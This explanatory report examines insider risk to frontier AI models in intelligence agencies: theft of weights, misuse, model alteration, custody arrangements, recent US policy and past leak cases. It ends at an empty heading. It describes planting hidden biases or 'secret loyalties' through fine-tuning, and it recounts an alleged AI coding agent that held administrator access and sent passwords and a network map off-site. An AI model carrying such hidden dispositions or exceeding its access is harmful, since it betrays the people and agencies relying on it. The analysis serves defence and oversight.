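# Insider access to powerful AI systems in intelligence agencies: how copying and misuse can be prevented

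## What is there to copy, and who counts as an insider?

Intelligence agencies collect and analyse secret information for governments, and some now do part of that work with general-purpose AI models, the technology behind commercial chatbots. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites the Congressional Research Service on US use of these models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

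The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Only a few companies make them, and an agency that uses one has to give access to analysts who type in questions, administrators who keep the servers running, and perhaps engineers from the company that built it. Some of these people could copy the model, and all of them could use it in ways nobody approved. Agencies have long experience of guarding secrets against their own staff, but a model differs from a secret document.

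### Weights, and why a copy matters

A large AI model is a very big file of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers process enormous quantities of text, compare the model's predictions with what actually comes next, and adjust the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. The weights stay fixed after training. To run the model, a computer converts a user's question into numbers, combines those with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and converts the result back into words.

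According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only two more things to use it: enough computing power to run it, and its architecture. The architecture is the plan for how the numbers fit together, a small piece of information that the thief might be able to infer from the weights. The thief avoids the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of running the model. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. RAND's figures date from the GPT-4 era and should not be taken as current prices.

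Analysts use a model through a larger system. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model, which is the trained artefact, from the system, which is an application built on the model with a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. One model can be used in many systems. In an agency, the system includes the login page, the record of who asked what, the filter that blocks certain requests and the link to classified databases. Someone who copies only the model's weights gets none of these. Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, because developers also train models to refuse certain requests. But a person who has the weights can train the model further and weaken the refusals.

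The main difference between a stolen model and a stolen document is that a document contains only what its authors wrote down, while a model can answer questions that nobody had thought of at the time of the theft. No filter blocks the new owner's questions, and the old owner has no log of them.

The other difference is in how far an agency can limit the damage after a leak. Neither documents nor weights can be recalled, but an agency that loses a document can sometimes change the cipher or move the source that the document describes. There is no obvious equivalent for weights. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors combined with inadequate protection. RAND counts at least one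 case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

A stolen model loses value over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months across language models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival could train an equivalent from scratch after two years with an eighth of the original computing power. The theft therefore mostly gives the rival a head start, but two years' use of a capability that few others have may be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

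The same work on algorithmic insights also covers the know-how an insider can take, meaning the techniques that make training cheaper or models better. Weights are a discrete file that an organisation can keep on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and an insider can pass it on in conversation. An agency that only uses a model may hold very little of this know-how, while the company's engineers hold a lot.

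An agency can also make a model more secret by fine-tuning it (training it a bit further) on the agency's own reports, because traces of those reports may end up in the weights. Hurel and colleagues point to research in which Nicholas Carlini and others partly reconstructed the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A copy of an agency's fine-tuned model could therefore leak both a capability and some classified text. Guarding a copy of an open-weights model is pointless when its developer has published the weights for anyone to download, but an agency still has reason to guard a version it has fine-tuned on classified reports.

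### Copying, misuse and alteration

Suppose an engineer who maintains an agency's AI servers copies the weights to a drive and takes it home. This is unauthorised copying, which means moving or duplicating the weights outside the places where the rules permit them. It requires read access to the weights or control of the machines that store them, and very few jobs need either. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not need flexible access to the full weights, so an organisation can put a restricted interface between users and the weights. RAND grades such defences on five security levels, from SL1 (enough against amateurs) to SL5 (meant to hold against the most capable states).

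Suppose an analyst who is authorised to use the model asks it to build a profile of a former partner from intercepted messages. This is misuse, the use of legitimate access for an unauthorised purpose, even though the weights stay in place and nothing leaves the building. It requires only what every user has, which is the ability to send queries and access to whatever data the system can reach. The analyst may not need to trick the model, because a request for a profile of a named person looks much like ordinary intelligence work.

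In a third case, a member of the team that fine-tunes the agency's model adds training examples that teach it to leave one company's name out of its reports. Analysts who know nothing about the change then get doctored answers to honest questions. Altering the model this way requires write access to its weights or a way to tamper with the fine-tuning data. Someone who can change the system's configuration, such as the standing instructions that accompany every query, can achieve a cruder version without touching the weights. The most serious alteration would be a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group.

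Hurel and colleagues draw a line here that is easy to miss. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so as to get round the model's safety training. The model itself does not change, and the effect ends with the session. Alteration persists, and it reaches everyone who uses the model afterwards. By this test a jailbreak by an employee is a form of misuse. (Their categories of access describe outside evaluators who test companies' models, but they fit agency staff well enough.)

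Distillation has features of both copying and misuse. It means sending a model a very large number of queries and training a second model to imitate the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models. Distillation requires only query access, but without the weights it produces an approximation of the original model. An agency that guards the weights perfectly could still lose part of their value this way, though so many queries should be noticeable on an internal network.

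### Who counts as an insider

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contains an executive order that President Obama signed that year and the US national policy that followed it. The policy defines an insider broadly, as "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource". Resources include people, buildings, information, equipment, networks and systems. An insider threat is the narrower risk that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. This definition can cover a careless analyst as well as a spy. Lawful whistleblowing falls outside it, and the order bars the bodies it creates from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

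Britain's definition of an insider comes from NPSA, the government's technical authority for personnel security. Since May 2023 it has covered anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. It goes beyond the American text by including past access and knowledge alone, and both matter for AI models. An engineer who resigns can't have memorised terabytes of weights, but can still know the architecture and have a good idea of how the security works. That engineer is still an insider under the British definition, but arguably not under the American one.

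NPSA's older definition covered only people who exploited their access or meant to. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, still prefer something like it: for them an insider is a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They remark that under the new British wording literally everyone is an insider, which is true. It is also why the broad sense works better for questions about access. An agency has to decide who can reach the weights before it knows who will betray it, so its controls must apply to the honest majority too. "Insider" here therefore means anyone with authorised access, and implies no suspicion. (Both papers extend the term to AI systems that have access of their own. The kinds described below are all people.)

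Insiders differ greatly in what they can access. The table compares five kinds of insider on the points that matter for an AI model. It describes typical arrangements, and a particular agency may well divide access differently.

| Kind of insider | What the person can usually reach | Who controls that access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary user, such as an analyst | The model's answers, and the data that the system connects to it | Managers approve it, administrators switch it on, security staff monitor it |
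| Privileged user, such as a system administrator | Permissions, servers, often the logs, sometimes the weights | Managers on paper; in practice, the few colleagues with the skill to check |
| Contractor | Whatever an employee in the same post can reach | The agency grants access; the contractor's firm hires, pays and dismisses |
| Vendor engineer | The model's software and updates, often the weights | The AI company directs the work; the agency decides who enters its own networks |
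| Senior official | Whatever subordinates can reach, by giving orders | More senior officials, and overseers outside the agency |

The kinds of insider overlap, since a privileged user can be an employee, a contractor or a vendor's engineer. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *privileged user* as anyone trusted to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. Pistillo and colleagues recount past cases from across the whole range. Chelsea Manning was an army intelligence analyst. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco, denied others administrative control over parts of the city's network. Edward Snowden worked for the National Security Agency as a contractor, Harold Martin was an IT specialist at a defence contractor, and Robert Hanssen was a senior FBI official.

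Vendor engineers are the hardest to classify. If the model runs on government machines, an engineer with access to them is an insider under the US definition. If it runs on the company's own servers, the engineer may have no access to any government resource, although the agency's questions pass through those servers. ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, has also published a version of the definition that covers any organisation and its own resources. Under that version, the engineer is an insider of the company, and the company is responsible for monitoring them.

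Senior officials may never need to log in to misuse a system, since a subordinate can run the query or copy the file on request. Martin and Mercer list authority over others among the things that make insiders so well placed to do harm. The American rules make agency heads "ultimately responsible" for their own insider threat programmes, and each head picks the official who runs the programme and receives that official's annual report. The policy's definition of an employee includes contractors and subcontractors but not the president or vice president.

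### Clearance, need to know, compartments and air gaps

A clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with classified information up to a certain level. It does not entitle the holder to any particular file. In the United States, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for a specific task, a requirement known as "need to know".

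A compartment limits access further. It is a body of information, or a system, open only to people on a named list. NIST's *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* defines two similar terms: "access level", a category within a classification that limits entry to authorised persons, and "access list", the roster of people whom guards may admit. Compartments reduce the number of places where a secret exists and the number of people who know all of it.

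An air-gapped network has no wired or wireless connection to any outside network. According to TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, a person moves data across the gap by copying it to a removable device, such as a USB drive, and carrying it over. The gap keeps out remote attackers but not the person carrying the drive, who is an insider.

### Three custody arrangements

Which of these people can copy a model depends largely on custody, meaning physical and technical control over the machines that store the weights and the keys that protect them. Three arrangements are possible, with variations.

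The company can host the model, keeping the weights on its own servers or a cloud partner's, while agency staff send queries over a network and receive answers. OpenAI described its general practice this way in October 2023, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. It said that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary, unreleased models beyond itself and Microsoft, and that outsiders used its most capable models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Under this arrangement, the people who could copy the weights work for the company or its cloud partner.

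The company can instead run the model inside a classified cloud, a set of data centres reserved for government work and separated from the public internet. Company engineers with government clearance install the weights there and keep the model running. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now operate on the US military's classified Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, but they do not specify who controls the weights there. Company engineers, cloud staff and government administrators may each have part of the access needed to copy the weights.

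The agency can instead hold the weights on its own machines, run by its own administrators, and give the company's engineers access only when it chooses. Any agency can do this with an open-weights model by downloading it. For a closed model, the company would have to hand over the weights, and there is no clear public record of a company doing so for an intelligence agency.

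## Which intelligence agencies use the most capable models, and under what rules?

Most of what the public knows about AI models inside intelligence agencies comes from journalists and the companies that supply the models. On-the-record statements by executives and published government documents are good evidence, while newspaper reports based on anonymous sources are weaker.

### Models on classified networks

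In May 2024 William Chappell, a Microsoft executive, told Bloomberg that his company had installed GPT-4 in a cloud that was isolated from the internet and reserved for US intelligence agencies. He said the model could read files but did not learn from them, so secret material in an analyst's question would not become part of the weights. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models for customers who work in classified environments. The company said these models refuse less often when given classified material. Analysts need this because they work with such material, but the models may also refuse an insider with bad intentions less often.

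OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers there and at two other nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos belongs to the Energy Department and is not an intelligence agency, but the case is relevant because OpenAI had to transfer unpublished model weights to a government computer. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it would do this or who would control access to the weights.

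The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects classified US networks. Axios reported in April 2026 that the NSA was using Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 5 June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the agency was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

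There is now little doubt that the NSA has used Mythos. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported later in June that parts of the agency had lost access amid a dispute between the government and Anthropic, which implies that they previously had it. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a US official had acknowledged a government test of Mythos on classified systems. The claims about offensive operations and embedded engineers are much less well supported, because they rest on one newspaper's report that neither the NSA nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed. If the report is right, the engineers are insiders under the US definition. It is not publicly known whether they could access the weights or read what NSA staff asked the model.

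The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, gets access to models before release to test them for national security risks. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it has renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, every major US developer of frontier models now takes part. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

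NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the models can do when they don't refuse. Evaluators from across the government can take part through a task force called TRAINS, which the NSA helped found in 2024. A few officials may therefore be able to use a model that is newer and less restricted than anything the public can buy. It is unclear from public accounts whether they send queries to the company's servers or receive the weights.

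Someone can also connect a frontier model to an agency's systems without approval. On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that a contractor from the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal Claude Code account to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies use. Claude Code is a tool that writes and runs software on the user's behalf. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) summarises allegations that the tool ran there for about two months with administrative access and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture replied that an independent investigation had found the allegations to be without merit, but did not make clear whether it was denying the connection itself.

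The network, NIPRNet, is unclassified and connected to the internet, and there is no evidence that anything reached the Pentagon's classified networks. According to TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'*, Defense Department staff were not allowed to use Claude at the time. If the account is accurate, the ban did not prevent the connection, and the contractor had enough access to make it without help. A Pentagon procurement clause requires contractors to report qualifying cyber incidents within 72 hours, whether or not AI is involved. Nobody has publicly established that the clause applied here.

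### The 2024 memorandum no longer applies

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, and the White House published an accompanying framework for agencies. The framework banned certain uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" ones. It also required each agency to keep a list of its high-impact uses and update it every year, which would at least have given overseers a place to start.

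President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the 2024 framework, though the section does not name it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

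The rescission of the 2024 framework took effect immediately, but the replacement policy was due 90 days later. Agencies' internal rules presumably stayed in force in the meantime, because agency heads must update them once the new guidance arrives. Older accounts of US policy that describe the 2024 framework as current are still out of date.

### Executive Order 14409 and the 30-day window

On 2 June, three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It mostly concerns cyber defence, but section 3 gives the government a way to see powerful models early.

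Several agencies, including the NSA, develop a classified set of tests for how good a model is at hacking. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. This access period ends before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release.

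All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing scheme. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal note, reports that officials had earlier considered a 90-day review. It also suggests that participation may be nearly compulsory in practice, since a company that stays out risks its reputation and may attract national security scrutiny.

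The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on several points, including "insider-risk". Officials and their contractors would have access during those 30 days, and the other requirements in the same clause cover confidentiality and intellectual property, which developers want protected. The White House therefore seems to accept that someone in government could steal or misuse a company's model. But the order does not define "insider-risk", list any measures against it, or specify what "access" means. A login to a model on the company's servers lets an official misuse it, while a copy of the weights on a government machine also lets an administrator steal it. According to Mondaq, safeguards for weights were among the matters left to implementation.

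The order allowed 60 days for that work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* puts the deadline for defining a covered model at 1 August 2026. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, and no later publication has come to light. The framework may well contain sensible insider controls, and the companies that have joined presumably know what they are, but outsiders can't check.

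### What Memorandum 11 contains on access and custody

NSPM-11 applies to the whole "national security enterprise", which covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. Its main purpose is to give more people access to more models. Agencies must make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to national security staff without delay, and buy them from several vendors. They must also set up joint exchanges for sharing data and models across separate secure networks. NSPM-11 also creates a reserve of AI specialists from outside government whom agencies can call on.

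There are good arguments for each of these. An agency that depends on one vendor is vulnerable if that vendor leaves, and analysts do worse work with poor tools. But every extra user is another person who could misuse a model, and a model exchange may put copies of the same weights in more places, each with its own administrators.

The memorandum's strongest provision on control applies to vendors. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade, or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the risk that a vendor's engineer secretly ships an altered update, but the memorandum has no comparable provision for an agency's own engineers, who could make the same change. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers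 of up to a year, but no provision covers what happens to such a company's model weights afterwards.

The memo comes closest to addressing the theft of models in section 4(c), which covers partnerships with AI companies that want help with security. The help may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, better protection for data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting". The section lists distillation as a danger. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the concern as foreign theft and manipulation, which fits the text. An insider can be working for a foreign service, and vetting is a standard defence against that, but the vetting in section 4(c) concerns the companies' employees. Government staff go through the ordinary clearance process, which predates these models.

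The public text of the memorandum does not contain the words "insider", "weights" or "audit". It addresses logging only indirectly, by requiring that systems be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. An agency could meet that requirement by checking a model's output for errors without monitoring who is using the model.

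The definitions section also includes "AI incident response", which covers the handling of performance problems and of "data loss or spillage", whether intentional or not. A stolen copy of the weights would probably count as data loss. The definition would not cover an analyst looking up a former partner, because the system works properly and no data need leave it. The operative sections of the public text never use the term, which may be left over from an earlier draft or used in the classified annex.

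Much therefore depends on documents that the memorandum requires others to write. The table lists those most relevant to insiders, with dates calculated from the signing on 5 June.

| Document | Who must produce it | Due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy on governing AI use in national security systems, with reporting requirements | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September 2026 |
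| Classified annex on sensitive issues | Not specified | 3 September 2026 |
| Strategy and guidance setting baseline AI security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and NSA director | 3 October 2026 |
| Standard methods for testing AI systems, including high-security ones | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 |

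All four dates have passed, though it is unclear how many of the documents the agencies finished on time. Rules on who may access the weights are most likely to appear in the baseline. The annex will not become public, but the memorandum requires White House review of the baseline "prior to publication", which suggests that at least part of the baseline should be published.

Another presidential memorandum that month re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, which coordinates cyber security policy for the government's most sensitive networks. It also made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for those networks, as New Kerala (2026) reported. The director decides which models count as covered, helps write the security baseline and runs an agency that uses the models. This concentrates technical expertise, but it also means the NSA helps set the standards for its own staff.

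Public criticism of the memorandum has mostly focused on other issues. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memorandum does prohibit unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and it makes commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance at every level. The prohibition would cover the analyst with the former partner, but enforcing it depends on someone noticing the violation, which takes records of use that the public text does not require.

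### What Congress has required

Congress has addressed insiders more explicitly than the president has, though only for contractors. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The standards must cover insider threats in a contractor's workforce and the theft of AI systems. They should apply to companies that supply the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which are part of the department. They don't cover the CIA, which is a separate agency.

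The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the committee reported it on 20 May, would create a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department for the intelligence agencies. The office could be useful because CAISI and its unreleased models are in that department, but the title of the section that would create it does not mention AI. Congress may still change the bill.

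### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September had directed agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the name does not imply anything about how capable the systems are. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

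The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play. It must also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and suggest improvements that existing law allows, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

That probably doesn't cover an agency's own insiders. Clayton's remarks on 17 October, reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), were about harm that companies' products do to others. His example was some of Anthropic's AI agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. He said the task force was considering mandatory reporting for developers. Such a rule would require companies to tell the government when their systems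 misbehave, but an intelligence agency would not have to disclose that one of its administrators had copied a model unless the task force chose to read "breaches" broadly.

Clayton also oversees the agencies that use these models. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that US intelligence agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models. His appointment gives them that role.

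The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which is its main contact with Clayton's group. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force coordinates investigations and prosecutions across the department and will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct that involves AI. Its targets include foreign states and individuals who misuse AI unlawfully, so it could in principle pursue an insider who stole a model, but only after the model had been copied.

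### Outside the United States

British officials have had access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, a body within the science ministry that tests models by agreement with their developers. The institute works with the British security services but is not one of them. GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, has not published an account of which frontier models it runs or who has access to them.

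The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so each member state decides what rules its intelligence agencies must follow. In Israel, the military's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was training its own language model on intercepted Palestinian communications, according to a March 2025 report by The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call. If the report is correct, only people who work for the unit or its suppliers could copy the model's weights and any traces of the intercepts in them.

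### What no public rule specifies

General security rules still apply to AI systems on classified networks. A 2011 order requires agencies to run programmes for detecting insider threats, and users must have a clearance and a need to know, whether they are opening a document or querying a model. Classified rules written for AI may also exist.

However, no public US document specifies who in an agency may read or copy a frontier model's weights, or whether one administrator can do it alone. None specifies how long an agency must keep records of what its staff ask the model, who outside the user's chain of command may read those records, or what rules apply to vendor engineers on agency premises. No published rule requires an agency that loses a copy of a company's model to tell the company. Executive Order 14409 limits pre-release access to 30 days, but it does not require the government to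 delete its copies when that period ends.

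## How have insiders taken secrets from intelligence agencies before?

Intelligence agencies had strict rules for documents and hacking tools long before they had AI models, but insiders still took both. Five cases since 2012 are publicly documented in enough detail to show what each insider could access and which control failed. Insiders took documents in three of these cases and working software in the other two. A sixth case, at OpenAI, is still before a court.

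### Three people who took documents

Edward Snowden worked as a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, mostly as a system administrator. His job was to keep systems running, so he could open far more files than he needed to read and had ordinary reasons to move them around. According to the House Intelligence Committee's 2016 review, he began mass copying in the summer of 2012 and copied about 1.5 million documents in total. The public learned of the copying in June 2013, when newspapers began to publish the documents.

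The 1.5 million total is best read as an upper estimate. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA at the time, said in 2014 that the agency could count the documents Snowden had touched but had no accurate way to count those he took. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received documents from Snowden, also disputed much of the committee's review.

The New York Times reported in February 2014 that NSA headquarters had software that flagged unusually large downloads, but the Hawaii site had not yet received it. Officials told the paper that colleagues had questioned Snowden about his activity a few times, and that his explanations sounded reasonable coming from an administrator. Suspicious copying by privileged users is generally hard to recognize, because moving large numbers of files is often their job. The NSA responded by promising a two-person rule for its administrators.

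Jack Teixeira, a junior airman, did IT support for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. He had a top secret clearance and could use the classified network to read intelligence reports unrelated to his work. From early 2022 he shared classified information with a small group on Discord, a chat platform, first as typed text and later as photographs. The Washington Post reviewed about 300 of the photographs. Officials seem to have noticed only in April 2023, after some of the documents had spread to more public sites. Teixeira pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in November 2024.

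According to the Air Force inspector general's 2023 report, people in his unit, including supervisors, had caught him taking notes on classified intelligence and had told him to stop looking at material unrelated to his job. Some knew of as many as four such incidents. A few deliberately kept the full details from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general concluded that a proper report from any of them would probably have ended the leak several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

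An FBI affidavit described a log entry showing that Teixeira opened one of the leaked documents about a day before its contents appeared online. Investigators used that entry in April 2023, once they had a reason to look for it.

The third case comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the US military. Nathan Laatsch joined the DIA in 2019 and worked with its Insider Threat Division, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* (2025). He was a data scientist and IT specialist for information security, as Mallin (2025) reported in *Intelligence agency IT specialist charged with attempting to provide classified information*. His job was technical, though Townhall's *Ex-Defense Intelligence Agency Insider Threat Officer Pleads Guilty to Espionage* (2026) calls him an "insider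 threat officer", which may suggest an investigator.

In March 2025 the FBI received a tip that someone had emailed a friendly foreign government to offer it classified information. An FBI agent posing as an official of that government corresponded with the sender, who turned out to be Laatsch. Over about three days in late April, and again in the second half of May, Laatsch copied classified material by hand at his desk and took the notes home. The FBI arrested him on 29 May. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and faces up to life in prison at a sentencing set for 27 January 2027, according to *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info* (Gokmen, 2026).

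Nothing in the public record suggests that the DIA's own monitoring raised the alarm. Software that flags file transfers can't detect copying by hand. The case has little bearing on model theft, because nobody can copy terabytes of weights with a pen, but it is relevant to misuse. An analyst who gets a model to write a profile of somebody can copy it onto one sheet of paper and carry it out of the building.

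### Two people who took working tools

On 7 March 2017 the publisher WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls this the largest data loss in the agency's history. The task force concluded that an employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016. The range is wide because the development network that held the tools did not record enough of what its users did.

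The task force also found that users of that network shared administrator passwords, that the agency had no effective control over removable drives, and that old data stayed available to everyone indefinitely. Most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments, and the team that built them had also failed to prepare for the tools' exposure. The agency did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later.

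The network had passed its security certification and met every CIA requirement then in force. The agency had good monitoring on its main office network, but it let the teams that ran specialised "mission systems" decide largely for themselves how to police them. Its reviews of privileged users focused on administrators of the office network and left out administrators of mission systems and developers with unusual access. Congress had exempted the intelligence agencies from cybersecurity directives that bind most civilian agencies. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, called this exemption a mistake in a 2020 letter.

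An agency could easily end up in roughly the CIA's position in 2016, with a technical team running its own AI servers under time pressure. The servers need unusual hardware and specialist staff, and agencies are under orders to put models into use quickly.

The employee was Joshua Schulte, a software developer. His first trial had ended without a verdict on the theft when FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020) appeared. A second jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years for this and other crimes. Prosecutors showed that he had fallen out with a colleague, that managers had warned him about restoring his own administrator rights, and that he still had access after they tried to remove those rights. The task force wrote, without naming anyone, that the agency had failed to coordinate its response to warning signs. Its medical, personnel,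 security and counterintelligence offices did not always share what they knew.

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris that finds flaws in software and builds tools to exploit them. Lawfare reports that he had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. Over three years he stole at least eight components of Trenchant's tools, which were meant only for the US government and select allies. He sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises the Russian government as a customer, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* (2025). In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

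The official statements do not explain how the company found out. TechCrunch reported in November 2025, from court documents and interviews with former employees, that Williams had full access to Trenchant's secure network, including its activity logs. In October 2024 the company learned that an unauthorised broker had one of its products, and it put Williams in charge of the internal investigation. SecurityWeek reported that he blamed a developer for a leak and fired him. If these reports are right, the thief could read the logs and ran the investigation, so even very good logs would not have helped until somebody else looked at them.

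### Why the stolen tools resemble weights

A stolen hacking tool lets its new owner break into computers they may not have been able to access before. Like AI model weights, and unlike an intelligence report, the tool gives its owner a capability they can use against new targets.

Someone who buys a capability also has more reason to keep it secret. Once people know about a hacking tool, software makers can fix the flaw it exploits, so a buyer who wants to keep using it stays quiet. The CIA discovered its loss because WikiLeaks published the data. The task force remarked that if the thief had worked for a foreign state and nobody had published the data, the agency might still not have known. Williams's buyer had no reason to publish, and Williams went on stealing for three years. A foreign intelligence service with a stolen frontier model would probably keep quiet too.

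The broker also paid Williams to provide "follow-on support" for the tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* (2026). An engineer who had worked on an agency's model could likewise help a buyer get it running efficiently, and keep helping long after the theft.

Stolen model weights differ from stolen hacking tools in two ways. Losing weights is worse in one respect, because no patch can make them useless. But a frontier model needs expensive hardware, while a hacking tool may run on a laptop. This limits the number of buyers for stolen weights, though a large state could easily afford the hardware.

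It is harder to judge whether the size of a model's weights would help protect them. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up about two terabytes if each number occupies two bytes, which is well within the range of what Schulte may have taken. But the task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder with the finished versions of all the tools. That folder was better protected than the rest, and its size of several terabytes made it harder to export. This is mildly encouraging for anyone guarding weights, but the evidence is weak. The CIA was partly guessing from what WikiLeaks had not published, and the case doesn't show whether the extra protection or the size made the difference.

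### An alleged bugging at a supplier

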